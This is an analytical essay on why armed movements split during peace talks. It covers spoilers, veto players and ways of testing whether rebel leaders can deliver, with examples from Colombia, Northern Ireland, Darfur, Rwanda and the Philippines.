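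On 29 August 2019 Iván Márquez, who had been the FARC's chief negotiator, announced in a video that he and other former commanders were returning to war. He accused the state of betraying the peace agreement. Rodrigo Londoño, the FARC's last commander-in-chief, condemned them, and the special court that tries wartime crimes expelled them from its lenient system. The great majority of former fighters stayed with the agreement.

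Márquez's accusation was self-serving but had some basis. More than 400 former FARC members have been killed since the agreement, and Iván Duque, the president in 2019, had campaigned against it. Colombia's Constitutional Court had ruled in 2017 that the state must carry out the agreement in good faith for three presidential terms. The ruling made it hard for Duque to abandon the agreement, but he could still implement it slowly. *Party Viability Factors in Peace Negotiations* (Bloom and Dicker, 2023) cites Colombia's internal deadlocks as an example of how hard it is to judge whether a government can deliver what it signs.

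The groups that refused the agreement have not stayed united either. In 2024 the largest of them split over whether to continue its own talks with the government.

### Why splits happen when leaders make peace

Duursma and Fliervoet compared years with and without peace talks in conflicts between governments and rebel groups. They found that a rebel group was more likely to split in years when talks began, were under way or produced an agreement. Leaders can put off arguments about goals during a war, but in negotiations they have to state their terms, and some members discover they were fighting for different goals. Fighting also often subsides during talks, which makes it safer for a subcommander to leave.

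They found no significant rise in splits while agreements were being carried out, which seems at odds with Márquez's return to arms. But their main data cover only years with at least 25 battle deaths, which they acknowledge makes such splits harder to detect, because fighting has often stopped by then.

Bakke, Cunningham and Seymour (2012), in *A Plague of Initials*, propose measuring a movement's fragmentation by how many organisations it contains, how strongly shared institutions constrain them, and how evenly power is spread among them. They expect the most infighting in movements with many organisations, weak institutions and no dominant group. Darfur's rebellion began in 2003 with two main organisations and moved towards that extreme as both broke up. Fighting between factions then spread across the region.

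On these measures, Irish republicans were fairly cohesive in 1997. They had several armed organisations, but the IRA was by far the strongest and had a convention that could settle disputes. This may be why the Real IRA remained small.

Bakke and colleagues use Darfur, Chechnya and Sri Lanka to illustrate their hypotheses, not to test them. Their statistical study of self-determination movements from 1960 to 2008 (Cunningham, Bakke and Seymour, 2012, *Shirts Today, Skins Tomorrow*) measures division only by the number of factions. It finds that movements with more competing factions commit more violence against the state, each other and civilians of their own ethnic group. Violence can also be a way to achieve cohesion. The Tamil Tigers became the dominant Tamil organisation in Sri Lanka in the 1980s largely by killing their rivals' leaders.

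### Spoilers

*Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000) revises a 1997 article that is the most influential account of those who attack a peace process. The article defines spoilers as leaders and parties who think an emerging peace threatens their power, world view or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. An inside spoiler signs an agreement and then fails to carry it out, while an outside spoiler attacks it without signing. The Real IRA was an outside spoiler, and Márquez began as an inside one.

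Stedman also sorts spoilers by what they want. Limited spoilers have a fixed and modest aim, greedy ones want more when the costs and risks are low, and total ones want all the power and will not compromise. He compares how international mediators and peacekeepers, mainly from the United Nations, handled five of them:

| Spoiler | Type | Main response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RENAMO, Mozambique | Limited | Concessions, tied to standards of behaviour | Success |
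| Khmer Rouge, Cambodia | Total | Going ahead without it | Success |
| State of Cambodia, the governing party | Greedy | Concessions | Failure |
| UNITA, Angola | Greedy | Concessions | Failure |
| CDR, Rwanda | Total | Threat to withdraw peacekeepers | Failure |

Stedman counts a case as a success if the spoiler ended up weaker relative to its opponents. Five cases are too few to establish which response works best, and a greedy spoiler is much easier to tell from a limited one afterwards. But a wrong diagnosis can be disastrous. In Angola, one of the failures, about 300,000 people died after UNITA rejected an election result in 1992.

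Rwanda is the most instructive case for judging whether a leader can get his followers to accept an agreement. President Juvénal Habyarimana signed a peace agreement in August 1993 and then delayed carrying it out. Some observers thought he secretly agreed with the extremists of the CDR, while others thought he feared they would kill him if he complied. American officials assumed that his followers would go along with him, so they concentrated on pressing him. The United Nations threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless he acted, but the extremists wanted them gone. In 1994 the extremists launched a genocide that killed more than 800,000 people in under three months.

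### Does peace hold among those who sign?

A war can be hard to end even if no group splits, because several groups may each have to agree. *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (Cunningham, 2006) calls these groups veto players and argues that each additional one leaves fewer deals that everyone would accept, makes it harder for groups to judge each other's strength, and gives each group a reason to hold out for better terms. Cunningham's book *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars* covers more than 200 civil wars since the Second World War. Its chapter *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (Cunningham, 2012) reports that a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. Some of this difference may come from state weakness, since a weak state is likely to have both more rebel groups and longer wars.

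Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, tested many mediators' conclusion that every group should sign a peace agreement. The study covered 82 agreements in 40 conflicts between 1989 and 2004, and counted peace as broken when fighting killed at least 25 people in a year. In wars with several rebel groups, leaving at least one out raised the risk of renewed fighting by 84%, but had no statistically significant effect on whether those who had signed kept the peace. Nilsson's explanation is that signatories expect the others to fight on and take this into account before they sign.

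Groups that stayed out of a peace agreement were twice as likely to fight as groups that signed. Nilsson estimates that peace with a signatory lasts about eight years, compared with two years for a group that didn't sign. Signing may not have caused the difference, because groups that are ready to stop fighting are also more likely to sign.

The finding about signatories is also uncertain, because signatories returned to war in only about 30 instances. Nilsson estimates that violence by excluded groups raises the risk that a signatory will fight by about 5%, but the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a risk roughly 60% lower to one more than twice as high. The data therefore do not show that violence by excluded groups makes signatories more likely to fight, but they do not rule out a large effect.

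Whether a signatory kept to an agreement also depends on who counts as a signatory. Nilsson's main analysis leaves out groups that emerge after an agreement. In the Philippines, the Moro National Liberation Front (MNLF) signed in 1996 and one of its factions later fought the government, but Nilsson treats the MNLF itself as having remained committed to peace. This is reasonable for a study of organisations, but outsiders who wanted the violence to stop would also count the faction, as they would the Real IRA.

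### The strongest faction or a common front

Negotiators who face a divided movement can make a deal with the strongest faction or wait until the factions agree on a common position. One reason to wait is that excluded groups usually keep fighting. Another is that a government may offer the first group less if it expects others to make their own demands later. But waiting can allow the most extreme faction to delay peace for everyone while people continue to die.

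Both sides can cite the Philippines. Nilsson presents the government's 1996 agreement with the Moro National Liberation Front (MNLF) as a success, because the MNLF kept to it while a rival, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), fought on. PCDN, a network for peacebuilders, uses the same talks as a warning. A government commission had recommended negotiating with both groups, but the government began with the MNLF alone. The MILF did not sign a final agreement until 2014. A joint deal might have saved many lives in those eighteen years, but it might have taken just as long to reach.

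Cunningham's idea of a veto helps decide between the two approaches. A group strong enough to continue the war has a veto even if it is not invited to the talks, so excluding it achieves little. A small group can still commit atrocities, as the Real IRA did, but it cannot keep a whole country at war. Negotiators should therefore usually go ahead if one faction clearly dominates, and protect those who sign from those who do not. They should try much harder for a common front if several factions are similarly strong. Without one, an agreement can split a movement, as in Darfur in 2006, when several factions left the Sudan Liberation Movement within hours because it had signed the peace agreement.

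The other side can also undermine a common front. Bloom and Dicker's interviewees said the Sudanese government exploited the divisions among Darfur's rebels and in some cases engineered new factions. Outsiders should therefore be suspicious when a government complains that it has nobody to negotiate with.

### Testing whether a leader can deliver

Bloom and Dicker, whose review draws heavily on interviews with negotiators, distinguish between the authority to negotiate, to commit and to implement. Many groups signed a peace agreement in the Central African Republic, but their representatives apparently could not commit their own leaders or fighters, and many of the groups later defected. Nearly two dozen governments and bodies recognised the Syrian Opposition Coalition, but it had little control over armed groups. At ceasefire talks in Astana in 2017, the Syrian government bypassed the coalition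 and dealt directly with some of those groups.

Cunningham and Sawyer, in *Conflict Negotiations and Rebel Leader Selection*, argue that a government has better reason to expect an armed group to hold together if the group chose its leader through a local process, such as an election. The government can test the leader's control more directly by asking for a temporary ceasefire before discussing the main issues. If the shooting stops everywhere on the agreed day, the leader evidently controls most of the fighters.

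However, a ceasefire is better evidence of leaders' control than of their intentions. The IRA's first ceasefire lasted seventeen months, which showed that its leaders could stop the violence, but the same leaders then resumed it. An inside spoiler may even welcome a pause as a chance to rearm.

Breaches are also hard to interpret. In April 2015, four months after the FARC declared an indefinite ceasefire, its fighters killed 11 soldiers in the province of Cauca. A local unit might have disobeyed orders, or the leaders might never have intended to stop fighting. The FARC called the attack self-defence, and the government resumed air strikes but continued peace talks.

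The most serious limitation is timing, because a split can take years to lead to fighting and most tests last far less than one year. Sinn Féin entered the talks about seven weeks after the IRA's second ceasefire began, but McKevitt did not leave until the autumn, and the Omagh bomb came the following August. Of the 53 splits that Duursma and Fliervoet identified, only 14 produced a group that was fighting on a large enough scale to be recorded in the same calendar year. The average delay was 3.4 years, though a few very long delays raise that figure, and about half the groups had appeared by the end of the following year.

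A series of increasingly demanding tests is therefore better than a single ceasefire. In 2015 FARC members and Colombian soldiers began clearing landmines together in the village of El Orejón, which required the FARC to reveal where it had laid them. Handing over weapons is a stronger test because it makes it harder for fighters to return to war. But negotiators who demand it too early may get nothing. Britain at first insisted that the IRA begin to disarm before Sinn Féin could join the talks, and the IRA refused. In January 1996 an international panel recommended disarming during the talks instead.
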